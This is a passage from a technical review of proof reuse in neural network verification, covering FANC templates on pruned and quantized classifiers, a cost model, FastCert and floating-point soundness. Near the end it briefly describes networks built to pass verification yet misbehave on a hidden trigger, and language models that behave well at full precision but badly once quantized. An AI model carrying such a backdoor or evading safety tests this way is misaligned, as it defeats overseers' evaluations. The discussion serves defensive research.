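The main direct evidence on whether templates transfer to compressed networks comes from experiments Ugare and colleagues published with FANC in 2022. They compressed four image classifiers in several ways and timed FANC against DeepZ, which had to prove every query in full.

### The networks and the attacks

| Network | Layers | Neurons | Templates per image | Seconds to make them |
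|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 7 fully connected | 1,400 | 16 | 11.21 |
| Convolutional, MNIST | 2 convolutional, 4 fully connected | 2,456 | 4 | 6.93 |
| Fully connected, CIFAR-10 | 7 fully connected | 1,400 | 4 | 26.48 |
| Convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 4 convolutional, 4 fully connected | 8,960 | 1 | 31.62 |

Ugare and colleagues trained all four networks to resist patch attacks, using a method Chiang and colleagues published in 2020. Ugare's group left out networks without robust training because verification mostly failed for them even before compression.

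They considered five kinds of change to an image:

- Three pixels anywhere in the image take any value. An MNIST image has about 80 million such sets of pixels, so the researchers sampled 1,000.
- Three pixels out of the 20 at the centre take any value, which gives 1,140 sets.
- The pixels in any one 2×2 patch take any value.
- The image rotates by up to 5° either way (MNIST only).
- Pixels that are already close to white become brighter (MNIST only).

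This list excludes the usual ε region because that region produces too few queries per image to offset the time spent creating templates. Ugare and colleagues report no overall speedup for it.

The quantization experiments used 25 images and stored the weights as 16-bit floating-point numbers, 16-bit integers or 8-bit integers. The pruning experiments used 10 images and only the patch attack. They removed the smallest weights in each layer in steps of 10%, up to 90%, and the paper describes no retraining between steps. In the convolutional networks, they pruned only the fully connected layers.

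### Validity and containment after quantization

The table shows the distance c between each quantized network and its original, the share of widened templates that were still valid, and the containment rate for each attack.

| Network | Format | c | Valid templates | Random pixels | Central pixels | Patch | Rotation | Brightness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 16-bit float | 2·10⁻⁷ | 75% | 99% | 99% | 99% | 95% | 99% |
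| | 16-bit integer | 2·10⁻⁶ | 75% | 99% | 99% | 99% | 91% | 99% |
| | 8-bit integer | 0.038 | 78% | 98% | 94% | 91% | 86% | 98% |
| Convolutional, MNIST | 16-bit float | 2.4·10⁻⁶ | 84% | 72% | 68% | 71% | 54% | 98% |
| | 16-bit integer | 1.2·10⁻⁵ | 84% | 72% | 67% | 70% | 41% | 97% |
| | 8-bit integer | 0.116 | 85% | 68% | 62% | 68% | 52% | 97% |
| Fully connected, CIFAR-10 | 16-bit float | 0.0023 | 54% | 91% | 79% | 88% | – | – |
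| | 16-bit integer | 0.078 | 54% | 89% | 74% | 86% | – | – |
| | 8-bit integer | 0.23 | 28% | 64% | 61% | 54% | – | – |
| Convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 16-bit float | 7.9·10⁻⁵ | 48% | 69% | 63% | 59% | – | – |
| | 16-bit integer | 7.4·10⁻⁴ | 48% | 66% | 55% | 53% | – | – |
| | 8-bit integer | 0.036 | 47% | 49% | 49% | 46% | – | – |

Many templates were already invalid on the nearly identical 16-bit floating-point copies, so the effect of coarser quantization is the difference between the 16-bit and 8-bit rows. The share of valid templates fell sharply on the fully connected CIFAR-10 network, from 54% to 28%, but hardly changed on the other three networks.

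As in the two-neuron example, one condition could fail without the other. On the fully connected MNIST network, a quarter of the templates were invalid, but 99% of patch queries still matched because a query needs only one valid template out of 16. On the convolutional MNIST network with 16-bit integers, 84% of the templates were valid, but they contained only 41% of the rotation queries, compared with 97% of the brightness queries.

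When Ugare and colleagues allowed one template for the whole image instead of 16, the containment rate for random pixels on the 8-bit fully connected MNIST network fell from 98% to 73%, and FANC took 1.64 times as long. On the convolutional CIFAR-10 network, however, one template contained 49% of queries, averaged over the attacks, and templates for 16×16 or 8×8 patches contained 44–45%.

On that network's 16-bit floating-point copy, the containment rate reached 69% for random pixels, although only 48% of templates were valid. With one template per image, the rate should not exceed the share of valid templates. FANC stops at the first region it cannot prove, so images without a valid template may contribute fewer queries to the average, which could explain the discrepancy.

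### Time saved on quantized networks

The next table gives FANC's speedup over DeepZ on the quantized network alone, excluding the time to make the templates. The last column, for the patch attack, also includes the time to make the templates and verify the original network.

| Network | Format | Random pixels | Central pixels | Patch | Rotation | Brightness | Patch, everything counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
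| Fully connected, MNIST | 16-bit float | 3.03× | 2.63× | 2.25× | 2.40× | 4.13× | 1.80× |
| | 16-bit integer | 3.28× | 2.23× | 2.24× | 2.03× | 3.25× | 1.80× |
| | 8-bit integer | 3.93× | 1.57× | 2.63× | 1.76× | 2.80× | 1.91× |
| Convolutional, MNIST | 16-bit float | 1.72× | 1.53× | 1.41× | 1.28× | 2.51× | 1.25× |
| | 16-bit integer | 1.72× | 1.52× | 1.40× | 1.32× | 2.00× | 1.25× |
| | 8-bit integer | 1.61× | 1.43× | 1.34× | 1.43× | 1.51× | 1.22× |
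| Fully connected, CIFAR-10 | 16-bit float | 1.50× | 1.51× | 1.64× | – | – | 1.29× |
| | 16-bit integer | 1.75× | 1.75× | 1.47× | – | – | 1.30× |
| | 8-bit integer | 1.00× | 1.14× | 1.13× | – | – | 1.10× |
| Convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 16-bit float | 1.37× | 1.28× | 1.41× | – | – | 1.20× |
| | 16-bit integer | 1.39× | 1.25× | 1.39× | – | – | 1.19× |
| | 8-bit integer | 1.19× | 1.26× | 1.28× | – | – | 1.15× |

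The median speedup was 1.55×. The maximum was 4.13×, for brightness changes on the fully connected MNIST network, where FANC took 9.22 seconds per image and DeepZ took 38.09. That speedup drops to 2.27× when everything is counted. Across all attacks, the fully counted speedups range from 0.99× to 2.35×, although Ugare and colleagues state a range of 1.1× to 2.27× in their text, with the 8-bit fully connected CIFAR-10 network as the only exception.

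The fully counted figures also include time that the templates save on the original network, so they don't isolate the benefit of transfer. Ugare and colleagues do not report a fairer test, which would compare transferred templates with new ones made on the compressed network. Their timings allow a rough estimate for patches at 8 bits, assuming new templates would match as often as transferred ones. On the fully connected MNIST network, making new templates would raise FANC's time from 11.5 to about 22.7 seconds, still below DeepZ's 30.28. On the convolutional CIFAR-10 network, the total would be about 148.8 seconds, almost the same as DeepZ's 149.84, so templates would save much time there only if the developer did not have to make them again.

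Containment rates explain only part of FANC's running time. For central pixels on the fully connected MNIST network, the rate fell from 99% with 16-bit floats to 94% with 8-bit integers, and FANC's time rose from 18.16 to 30.22 seconds. DeepZ takes 47.31 seconds for all the queries, so five more misses per hundred queries should add only about 2.4 seconds. The missed queries may have been unusually slow, or a few difficult images may dominate the average. On the 8-bit fully connected CIFAR-10 network, 64% of the random-pixel queries matched a template, yet FANC and DeepZ both took 70.31 seconds.

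Widening the templates helped with pruning as well as quantization. With 30% of the weights removed from the fully connected CIFAR-10 network, widening raised the speedup from about 1.4× to about 1.7×.

### Where pruning breaks the templates

For pruned networks, Ugare and colleagues report c and the timings but not how many templates were valid or how many queries matched. The median speedup was 1.48×, which again excludes the time to make the templates. Each cell below gives the speedup, followed by c.

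| Share pruned | Fully connected, MNIST | Convolutional, MNIST | Fully connected, CIFAR-10 | Convolutional, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.72× (0.003) | 1.49× (0.0005) | 1.83× (0.0008) | 1.40× (0.0002) |
| 30% | 2.75× (0.027) | 1.53× (0.009) | 1.71× (0.004) | 1.41× (0.0002) |
| 50% | 2.77× (0.069) | 1.51× (0.039) | 1.55× (0.015) | 1.44× (0.0002) |
| 60% | 2.78× (0.10) | 1.49× (0.086) | 1.46× (0.016) | 1.41× (0.014) |
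| 70% | 1.09× (0.16) | 1.48× (0.16) | 1.40× (0.041) | 1.41× (0.014) |
| 80% | 0.97× (0.27) | 1.36× (0.27) | 1.27× (0.078) | 1.40× (0.015) |
| 90% | 0.99× (0.62) | 0.97× (0.47) | 1.16× (0.30) | 1.31× (0.017) |

On the fully connected MNIST network, the speedup drops sharply between 60% and 70%. FANC's time rises from 10.62 to 26.26 seconds while DeepZ's barely changes, so the templates must have stopped working for most queries. At 80%, FANC is slower than DeepZ because it runs nearly all the same calculations and also checks the templates. The convolutional MNIST network has a similar drop between 80% and 90%.

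The speedup declines on the fully connected CIFAR-10 network for a different reason. The templates still work, but the pruned network takes less time to verify without them. FANC takes 42.11 seconds at both 10% and 90% pruning, while DeepZ's time falls from 77.13 to 48.95 seconds. Ugare and colleagues don't explain why DeepZ gets faster. Pruning may leave fewer unstable neurons in the later layers, and FANC mostly skips those layers anyway.

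The steady results on the convolutional CIFAR-10 network come from an easier test. The network's templates sit at a convolutional layer, and the researchers pruned only the fully connected layers after it. The layers up to the templates are therefore the same in every version, so each query has the same abstract shape there as it did before pruning. Pruning could still make a template invalid, but any shape that a template contained before pruning stays inside it.

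Stored templates would save a developer time on all four networks if the developer verified all ten versions of each, from unpruned to 90% pruned. Including the time to create the templates, the total speedup was 1.73× on the fully connected MNIST network, 1.46× on the fully connected CIFAR-10 network and 1.36× on the two convolutional networks. If the developer stopped at 60% pruning on the fully connected MNIST network, the total speedup would be about 2.4×.

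Some of the heavily pruned versions may be too inaccurate to use, but the published results don't report their accuracy. Han and colleagues found that AlexNet began to lose accuracy once they removed about two thirds of its connections without retraining. If the fully connected MNIST network behaves similarly, its templates fail at about the point where a developer would have to retrain it. Ugare and colleagues did not test whether templates survive retraining.

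FANC's speedup on patches was higher at 50% pruning than at 8-bit quantization on all four networks. Li and Li found that unsat cores held up better under quantization than under pruning, but they pruned and quantized different networks. Which type of compression is better for proof reuse probably depends on how severe each is for the network in question.

### What c predicts

In Ugare and colleagues' pruning results, FANC's speedup seems to hold until c reaches a threshold, although the paper describes the speedup as inversely proportional to c. On the fully connected MNIST network, the speedup does not fall as c grows more than thirtyfold between 10% and 60% pruning, but the templates fail as c then rises from 0.10 to 0.16.

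The threshold differs between networks. At 70% pruning, c is 0.16 for both MNIST networks, but the speedup is 1.09× for the fully connected one and 1.48× for the convolutional one. At 80%, c is 0.27 for both, and the speedups fall to 0.97× and 1.36×. The convolutional CIFAR-10 network quantized to 16-bit floats has a far smaller c than the fully connected one quantized to 16-bit integers, but its patch containment rate is 59%, compared with 86% for the fully connected one.

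Such differences are unsurprising, because c measures relative change, whereas a template fails when the change exceeds the template's margin. Networks with the same c can have very different margins. Because c is the maximum over all layers, it also doesn't distinguish a change in the prefix, which can break containment, from a change in the suffix, which can make the template invalid. A developer can use c to compare versions of one network, preferably after timing FANC on a few of them.

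Several published values of c are also uncertain. For the 8-bit fully connected CIFAR-10 network, Ugare and colleagues list 0.23 in a table and 1.92 in the text. A c of 1.92 would mean that, at some layer, the two networks' outputs differ by almost twice the original's largest value. The timings don't show which is right. For the fully connected MNIST network at 70% pruning, c is 0.16 in the table and 0.1 in the text. With no weights pruned, the convolutional CIFAR-10 network should have a c of zero, but the published value is 0.00023.

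### Larger networks, ordinary training and fewer bits

The largest of the four networks has 8,960 neurons and eight layers. In a deeper network, FANC could skip more layers after a match, but rounding errors would also build up over more layers, making a wide template harder to prove valid. The experiments don't show which effect would be stronger.

They also don't cover networks without robust training. Das and colleagues, a team that includes all three FANC authors, later tested templates on such networks without compressing them. They used queries that changed varying numbers of pixels, sometimes more than 100. With templates fixed at layers 2 and 3, the containment rates on one set of queries were:

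| Network | Queries DeepZ proved | Containment rate |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, standard training | 96.5% | 56.0% |
| MNIST, adversarial training | 92.6% | 0.5% |
| CIFAR-10, standard training | 54.3% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training | 58.1% | 0.0% |

DeepZ proved more than half the queries on every one of these networks, even without certified training. But an image counts as robust only if all its queries pass, which may be why Ugare and colleagues saw mostly failures. Choosing the template layers separately for each network raised the rate at which templates contain queries to 88.7% on the adversarially trained MNIST network, but only to 10.2% on its CIFAR-10 counterpart, and the rate stayed at zero on the CIFAR-10 network with standard training. These are the rates before compression changes any weights.

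Eight-bit quantization is no longer aggressive. Xu and Singh cite work that compresses language models to 3 or 4 bits per weight with negligible loss of accuracy. With FANC's symmetric scheme, a 4-bit grid would have steps about 18 times as wide as an 8-bit grid over the same range. The existing results give little basis for predicting how this would affect c. Going from 16-bit to 8-bit integers makes the steps about 258 times as wide on every network, but it multiplied c by about 19,000 on the fully connected MNIST network and by 49 on the convolutional CIFAR-10 network.

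No independent team appears to have repeated the FANC experiments or published results for the tool on other compressed networks. Later work has mostly moved to complete verifiers, including IVAN, the tree-based method from *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks*. In *Efficient Incremental Verification of Neural Networks Guided by Counterexample Potentiality*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compare their own tool, Olive, with IVAN. They report that Olive does better on problems with counterexamples and about equally well on properties that hold.

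## When reuse is faster than verifying again

In FANC's tests, templates made verification up to four times as fast on one network and no faster on another. Das and colleagues derived a formula for the time templates save, then measured where the saving disappears. They reused proofs on one network at a time, but the formula also fits a compressed network if one term is changed.

### A cost model for templates

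Suppose that a network has L layers, that the verifier needs time ν to push a shape through each layer, and that one image generates r queries. Verifying every query from scratch takes rLν. With m templates at layer k, the verifier spends its time on four tasks:

- Making the templates takes λmLν, where λ is the number of full verification runs that each template needs.
- Pushing every query through the prefix takes rkν.
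- Comparing the queries with the templates takes rηm, where η is the time for one comparison.
- Pushing the unmatched queries through the suffix takes r(1 − ρ)(L − k)ν, where ρ is the containment rate.

The speedup S is rLν divided by the sum of these four times:

S = 1 / (1 + λm/r + ηm/(Lν) − ρ(L − k)/L).

Here λm/r is the time spent making the templates and ηm/(Lν) is the time spent looking them up, both as fractions of the verification time without templates. Matches save a fraction ρ(L − k)/L of that time, so templates reduce the total time if ρ(L − k)/L is larger than λm/r + ηm/(Lν).

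Suppose a seven-layer network has one template at layer 2, and we verify the 729 patch queries of an MNIST image. Let λ = 10, and assume a lookup takes 1% as long as a full run. If 90% of the queries match, S = 1/(1 + 0.014 + 0.010 − 0.643), or about 2.6. If none match, S is 0.98, so verification takes about 2% longer than without the template. Reuse breaks even when 3.3% of the queries match.

### The ceiling and the cost of a layer

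If every query matched and templates added no time, S would reach its maximum of L/k, which is 3.5 in this example. FANC's best result, 4.13×, seems to exceed that maximum. It excludes the time to make templates and comes from a network that Ugare and colleagues list as seven linear layers, with templates at layer 2.

Whether it does depends on how they count layers. They define a weighted sum and the ReLU after it as two layers, so layer 2 ends at the first ReLU and the ceiling is about 7. If a layer includes both steps, as seems to be the case in their list of networks, the ceiling is 3.5 and the layers cannot all have taken equal time. Unequal times would be unsurprising with DeepZ, because its noise symbols accumulate from layer to layer. Das and colleagues acknowledge that cost varies with the type and size of the layer, and suggest a model that allows for this.

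The model also assumes that a verification run takes the same time for a template as for a query. On the convolutional CIFAR-10 network, FANC took 31.62 seconds to make one template, about a fifth of the time DeepZ took for an image's patch queries. With 961 patches per image, this corresponds to a λ of about 200, although the search usually takes only five to ten attempts. This template's region lets all 3,072 colour values vary, so its zonotope starts with 3,072 noise symbols, compared with 12 for a 2×2 patch. DeepZ may also have run fewer than 961 queries on some images, because it stops at the first failure.

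### Why reuse needs many queries

The cost of making templates is spread over all the queries that use them. With the other values from the example and a containment rate of 90%, the speedup depends on r as follows:

| Queries per image | Speedup |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10× |
| 16 | 1.01× |
| 100 | 2.1× |
| 729 | 2.6× |
| 75,000 | 2.7× |

An ordinary ε region is a single query, so the verifier would do the work of ten full proofs to save at most five sevenths of one proof. This is why FANC had no overall gain on such regions.

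Sharing work between images could avoid this. *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) groups images on which the network computes similar values and verifies their ε regions together, starting from an intermediate layer. If the joint proof fails, the tool separates the region that may not be robust and reuses its results about the rest.

The original network's templates already exist, so the verifier only has to push each one through the compressed network's suffix. This shrinks the term λm/r to about m(L − k)/(Lr). With λ = 200 and 961 queries, the saving is about 21% of the time verification would take without templates. With 75,000 queries, it is less than 0.3%. Templates are therefore more worthwhile when there are many queries, but there is then little reason to transfer old ones instead of making new ones on the compressed network.

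### Jointly stable neurons

A developer can measure most of the model's terms from a few runs, but the containment rate depends on how much the queries differ from one another. Das and colleagues explain this rate in terms of unstable neurons.

An interval that contains one crossing zero must cross zero itself. So if a template T contains the queries Q₁, …, Qₙ just before a ReLU layer, then

Unstable(Q₁) ∪ … ∪ Unstable(Qₙ) ⊆ Unstable(T).

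T can have additional unstable neurons. For example, a neuron that is always on in one query and always off in another is stable in both, but it is unstable in T because any interval that covers both cases crosses zero. Das and colleagues found no such neurons in their experiments.

To measure how far the queries agree, they calculate the share of a layer's neurons that are jointly stable, meaning stable in at least a fraction p of the queries. For example, ten queries on a layer of 200 neurons might each have ten unstable neurons. If the same ten are unstable every time, 95% of the layer is jointly stable at p = 1, and a template for all ten queries may need only ten unstable neurons. If each query has a different ten, the share at p = 1 is 50%, and the template needs at least 100. At p = 0.9 the share is 100%, because no neuron is unstable in more than one query. A steep fall as p approaches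 1 therefore means that the instability is scattered, and a template for all the queries is likely to be too imprecise to prove.

### Six ways of training a network

Das and colleagues tested this on MNIST and CIFAR-10, with six networks for each dataset. All had seven layers of 200 neurons, and they differed only in training:

- standard training;
- PGD, a form of adversarial training;
- SABR, the small-box method that CACTUS builds on;
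- TAPS, which combines adversarial examples with interval bounds;
- CURE, which trains for several kinds of input region at once;
- a certified defence against patches, the method behind all four of FANC's networks.

For each of 100 images per network, the experiment generated 1,000 queries that changed between 1 and 30 random pixels, and measured how many fitted a single template at each layer. It was repeated with patches and, on MNIST, with small rotations combined with changes in contrast and brightness.

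At the first layer, joint stability usually fell quickly as p rose, and very few queries matched. At later layers, joint stability fell less and more queries matched. The four certified methods generally gave higher containment rates than standard training or PGD, but their rates varied. At layer 2 on MNIST, the rate was roughly 80% for TAPS and below 60% for the patch defence.

The clearest exceptions were the CIFAR-10 networks with standard and PGD training, where early layers had high joint stability but almost no queries matched. Stability means only that an interval doesn't cross zero, so two stable intervals can be far apart. The intervals [1, 2] and [8, 9] are both stable, but a template covering both must stretch from 1 to 9, which may be too wide to prove. The CURE network on MNIST was an exception in the other direction. Its joint stability dropped at the strictest values of p,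 but 60–80% of queries still matched from layer 2 onwards, since a template can be useful without covering every query.

Das and colleagues conclude that joint stability effectively explains containment, but high joint stability is better read as a precondition for covering nearly all the queries with a few templates. Depth may also account for part of the correlation, because joint stability and containment both rise towards the later layers.

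### FastCert

Since no fixed choice of layers suits every network, Das and colleagues built FastCert, a tool that makes the choice separately for each image. It doesn't use joint stability. It estimates the containment rate directly before the main verification starts:

1. At each candidate layer, make sets of one, two and four templates.
2. Push 200 sample queries to that layer and count how many fit inside a template.
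3. Compare the result with the break-even rate from the cost model, (λm/r + ηm/(Lν)) · L/(L − k).
4. Keep the set with the highest rate at each layer that passes. If no layer passes, verify without templates.

With 200 samples, an estimated rate near 50% has a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points. That is usually accurate enough, because most layers' rates are well above or below the break-even rate. On one MNIST image, FastCert chose two templates each at layers 2 and 3, and one each at layers 4 and 5.

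In the main experiment, Das and colleagues proved robustness against changes to any three pixels. There are too many triples to check one by one, so they used two tools, Calzone and CoVerD, that cover the triples with larger sets of pixels. A proof that the network is robust when 50 pixels can all take any value also covers the 19,600 triples among them. If the proof fails, the tools split the set into smaller ones. The resulting queries vary widely in size, and some let more than 100 pixels change.

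The experiments used up to 75,000 queries on each of ten images, or up to 750,000 per network. They covered 48 configurations, combining six networks on each of two datasets with two query generators and two abstract shapes. The networks had between 1,400 and 8,448 neurons. SABR and TAPS networks were left out because the verifier could prove far fewer of these queries on them. The table shows the results for Calzone with DeepZ. "Fixed" means one template at each of layers 2 and 3, and speedups are relative to using no templates.

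| Dataset and training | Queries proved | Matched, fixed | Matched, FastCert | Speedup, fixed | Speedup, FastCert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, patch defence, medium | 92.4% | 57.8% | 85.2% | 1.28× | 1.41× |
| MNIST, patch defence, large | 88.4% | 87.0% | 98.6% | 1.91× | 2.10× |
| MNIST, patch defence, convolutional | 84.5% | 68.4% | 72.0% | 1.08× | 1.06× |
| MNIST, CURE | 44.5% | 43.7% | 85.3% | 1.12× | 1.24× |
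| MNIST, PGD | 92.6% | 0.5% | 88.7% | 0.91× | 1.17× |
| MNIST, standard | 96.5% | 56.0% | 90.2% | 1.21× | 1.34× |
| CIFAR-10, patch defence, medium | 97.6% | 43.1% | 60.9% | 1.20× | 1.25× |
| CIFAR-10, patch defence, large | 95.2% | 46.3% | 68.4% | 1.31× | 1.45× |
| CIFAR-10, patch defence, convolutional | 85.3% | 58.5% | 84.5% | 1.01× | 1.08× |
| CIFAR-10, CURE | 94.8% | 3.5% | 31.5% | 0.94× | 1.02× |
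| CIFAR-10, PGD | 58.1% | 0.0% | 10.2% | 0.92× | 1.05× |
| CIFAR-10, standard | 54.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.90× | 0.99× |

The match rates appear to be percentages of the proved queries, not of all queries. The MNIST network trained with CURE has a match rate of 85.3%, but only 44.5% of its queries were provable. If so, about 38% of all its queries matched. Even if each match skipped the whole network, the speedup could be at most about 1.6×, so the measured 1.24× is closer to the limit than it seems from the 85.3% match rate.

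FastCert was faster than fixed templates in 46 of the 48 configurations, tied in one and was slightly slower in one, with an average speedup of 1.13×. Where reuse was futile, fixed templates slowed verification by 10.1% on average and FastCert by 1.6%. A lookup can also take much longer than the 0.01 in the worked example. Where nothing matched, two fixed templates added roughly 9–16% to the running time. Making the templates added almost none of that time because there were so many queries per image, so each lookup must have taken about 4–8% of a full run.

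FastCert's published speedups over verification without templates average 1.24×, and the gain was 8% or less in half of the configurations. Every speedup above 1.5× came from the large network with the patch defence. All of FANC's results come from networks trained the same way, so templates would probably save less time on other networks.

### Untested on compressed networks

Das and colleagues did not compress any of these networks, so nobody has shown that joint stability predicts whether templates still work after pruning or quantization. The two-neuron example gives a reason to doubt it. On the original network, h2 is unstable for both queries, I1 and I2, so only half of the hidden layer is jointly stable, yet the template T contains both queries. Pruning makes h2 stable for both queries, which raises joint stability to 100%, but T no longer contains either query because h2 now exceeds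 the template's limit.

Joint stability also depends only on the prefix, so it cannot detect templates that a change in the suffix has made invalid. FastCert's sampling step looks more promising for compressed networks. A developer could check the old templates on the new suffix, run 200 queries through the new prefix, and count how many match a template.

### Fast verifiers on graphics processors

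Templates have to be faster than the verifier a developer would otherwise use. FANC and FastCert both measure their speedups against DeepZ or plain boxes. The choice of implementation can affect running time more than templates do. DeepZ took 2.10 seconds to verify the 729 patches of an MNIST image in Fischer and colleagues' experiments and 31.71 seconds in FANC's, on networks of the same size, both trained against patches. The hardware and software differed, but this fifteenfold gap is far larger than any speedup from templates.

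The leading verifiers now run on graphics processors (GPUs). *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that α,β-CROWN won again, solving 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track. Vibecheck, built in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, came second with 3,108. The contest runs each problem separately, and a batch mode is only an idea for future years, so the results don't show how these tools would handle hundreds of related queries.

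GPUs should help most with batches. *Closing the Loop* (2026) notes that a verifier can propagate bounds for many subproblems in parallel, and the verifier in *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) solves up to 2,000 at once. A batch of that size could hold all 729 patch queries. Searching for a template is harder to run in parallel because each attempt depends on the result of the previous one. In the worked example, the ten runs needed for a template would save time only if the whole batch took at least as long as about 16 single runs. Removing the matched queries may also save little time if the GPU would have processed them alongside the others.

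A tighter verifier can also reduce the number of queries. *Tight Robustness Certification Through the Convex Hull of ℓ0 Attacks* (Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen, 2025) improves the GPU verifier that CoVerD normally calls. The usual bound for a set of 50 pixels allows all 50 to change at once, although the attacker can change only t of them. The new bound counts only the t most harmful changes. In the paper's example, a neuron has the value 3.95 on the unchanged input, and changing each of three inputs can lower it by at most 1.4, 3 and 11.55. If all three can change, the lower bound is −12. If only two can, it is −10.6, which is tight enough to prove the property at the output.

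With this bound, CoVerD can prove larger sets of pixels and needs fewer calls. On its hardest benchmarks, it ran between 1.24 and 7.07 times as fast, with a geometric mean of 3.16. FastCert's best speedup on queries from CoVerD was 2.04×. These speedups are not directly comparable, because Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen timed complete verification on eight GPUs, while Das and colleagues timed only the incomplete part on one GPU. A developer could combine the two methods, but templates would save less because there would be fewer queries.

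Templates might save more time with verifiers such as DeepPoly and CROWN, which bound each layer by working back to the input. If bounding layer i takes i times as long as bounding layer 1, the first two layers of a seven-layer network take only 3/28 of the total time, and the maximum speedup rises from 3.5 times to about 9. Das and colleagues tried DeepPoly but found it too slow for their experiments. On one network, it took about eight times as long as DeepZ, even without templates.

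On the hardest queries, a complete verifier spends most of its time splitting the problem into cases. In one test that Ladner and colleagues describe, α,β-CROWN ran on 60,000 robustness queries for networks with certified training and left 2,994 unsettled after 1,000 seconds each, a total of more than 800 hours. Current templates would not shorten that search, because they replace only a single pass through the suffix. Stored conflicts and case trees are better suited to shortening it.

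## Whether a proof covers the arithmetic of the deployed network

Most of the proofs described so far are about a network that computes with real numbers. A device stores each number in a fixed number of bits and rounds after almost every operation, so its outputs differ slightly from those in the proof. The verifier also rounds. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) treats rounding in the network's execution and rounding in the verifier's calculation as separate problems. A proof checker that uses exact arithmetic, like the one by Desmartin and colleagues, solves only the problem of rounding in the verifier.

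### Three changes in the arithmetic

Rounding the weights produces a different network but does not change the type of arithmetic it uses. In the two-neuron example, rounding to quarters raises h1 at (0.5, 0.5) from 1.05 to 1.125. A verifier covers this change if it uses the rounded weights.

Integer execution also rounds the values passed between layers. Suppose, as before, that a device stores this network's weights in quarters, and its inputs and hidden values in tenths. At (0.5, 0.5), the sum for h1 is 5·5 + 4·5 = 45. The device divides by 4, discards the fraction and stores 11, so h1 is 1.1 instead of 1.125.

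The device also saturates, replacing any value too large to store with the largest value it can hold. With three bits per hidden value, the limit is 0.7. At x1 = 1, x2 = 0.2, real arithmetic with the rounded weights gives h1 = 1.45 and h2 = 0.85, and the first class wins by 1.45 to 1.0625. The device stores 0.7 for both hidden values, so the scores become 0.7 and 0.875 and the second class wins. A proof that accounts only for the rounded weights would not cover this change in the predicted class.

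The third change comes from floating-point arithmetic, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits, so the gap between neighbouring numbers grows with their size. Rounding to the nearest available number can make a sum depend on the order of its terms. In 32-bit floating point, numbers near 100 million are 8 apart, so adding 1 to 100,000,000 and then subtracting 100,000,000 gives 0, while subtracting 100,000,000 from itself and then adding 1 gives 1. Integer sums don't depend on the order unless they overflow.

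Neural network software computes long sums of products in whatever order suits the hardware, and the order can change the result. *TAO* (2025), which proposes a way to check results computed on somebody else's machine, notes that how software merges and schedules operations can also change the result. The same network and input may therefore give slightly different outputs on different runs.

### What each method models

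In FANC's experiments, Ugare and colleagues convert the quantized weights back to floating point at inference and run ordinary floating-point code. Their proofs therefore cover rounded weights but not integer execution. The proofs suit a device that quantizes weights only to save memory, but not hardware such as Tesla's self-driving chip, which, according to Zhang and colleagues, stores all data and weights as 8-bit integers.

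| Method | Rounded weights | Rounded and saturated values between layers | Floating-point rounding in the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| FANC | yes | no | partly, through DeepZ |
| MUC-G4 | yes | no | no |
| CACTUS | yes | no | no |
| QEBVerif | yes | yes | no, for the original network |
| QA-IBP and exact integer verifiers | yes | yes | does not arise |

For a quantized network, Li and Li change only the weights and biases in MUC-G4's constraints. Xu and Singh define quantization as using fewer bits for both weights and activations, but they do not describe integer execution.

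Even a proof that covers integer execution holds only for the rounding rule that the verifier models. QEBVerif rounds to the nearest integer, whereas Giacobbe and colleagues' formula discards the fraction. Dividing 55 by 4 gives 14 under the first rule and 13 under the second. QEBVerif's exact stage also relies on Gurobi, a solver that computes in floating point.

Incremental Randomized Smoothing (IRS) depends less on the details of the arithmetic because it runs the compressed network instead of modelling it. If the developer evaluates the samples on the deployed device, the measured disagreement includes the effects of that device's arithmetic.

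### Verified networks that gave the wrong label

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, looked for inputs on which a network violates a verifier's guarantee. They trained small convolutional networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and used MIPVerify, a complete verifier that models the network in real arithmetic but solves the problem in floating point. From each dataset they took 32 images that MIPVerify had proved robust, and adjusted the brightness of each until MIPVerify could only just prove robustness. They then searched for a counterexample on each of five standard implementations of the convolutional layers, two for CPUs and three for GPUs.

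They found one in 82 of the 320 cases. All five implementations failed at least once, but their failure rates differed widely. The Winograd method, which rearranges a convolution to run faster but introduces larger rounding errors, accounted for 32 of the 82 failures.

These images were deliberately borderline, so the 82 cases don't show how often ordinary images would fail. An incomplete verifier also has some accidental protection because its loose bounds leave a gap between what it can prove and the true boundary. CROWN, the predecessor of α,β-CROWN, proved 29 of the 32 original MNIST images but none of the borderline versions. Jia and Rinard could still make CROWN give a wrong result by designing the network themselves.

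Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021), in *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, also designed the network, but they made rounding change its behaviour completely instead of nudging an input over a boundary. The design exploits the fact that the network and the verifier add numbers in different orders. MIPVerify gave the wrong answer for all 8,500 versions of a small network they tried, with each of three solvers. They also showed how to hide such a component in an ordinary digit classifier, which would then pass verification as before but misbehave whenever a chosen pattern appears in the image.

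Adding tiny random changes to the weights defeats this attack, but Zombori and colleagues expect that others are possible. A designer can also build a network that behaves as verified in some deployment environments but swaps its classes in another. Even a verifier with no numerical errors cannot detect this if it analyses only the full-precision network. Researchers have also shown that someone can build a language model that behaves well at full precision but badly once quantized, so the original's safety-test results may not apply to the compressed model.

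### How much it matters for ordinary networks

Murray asked whether rounding also defeats a deliberately cautious certifier. This certifier calculates an upper bound L on how fast the margin can change as the input moves. It accepts an image if the margin is greater than L·ε, where ε is the radius, measured as in randomized smoothing. Its own calculation is exact, and it has a formal proof of correctness for networks that run in real arithmetic.

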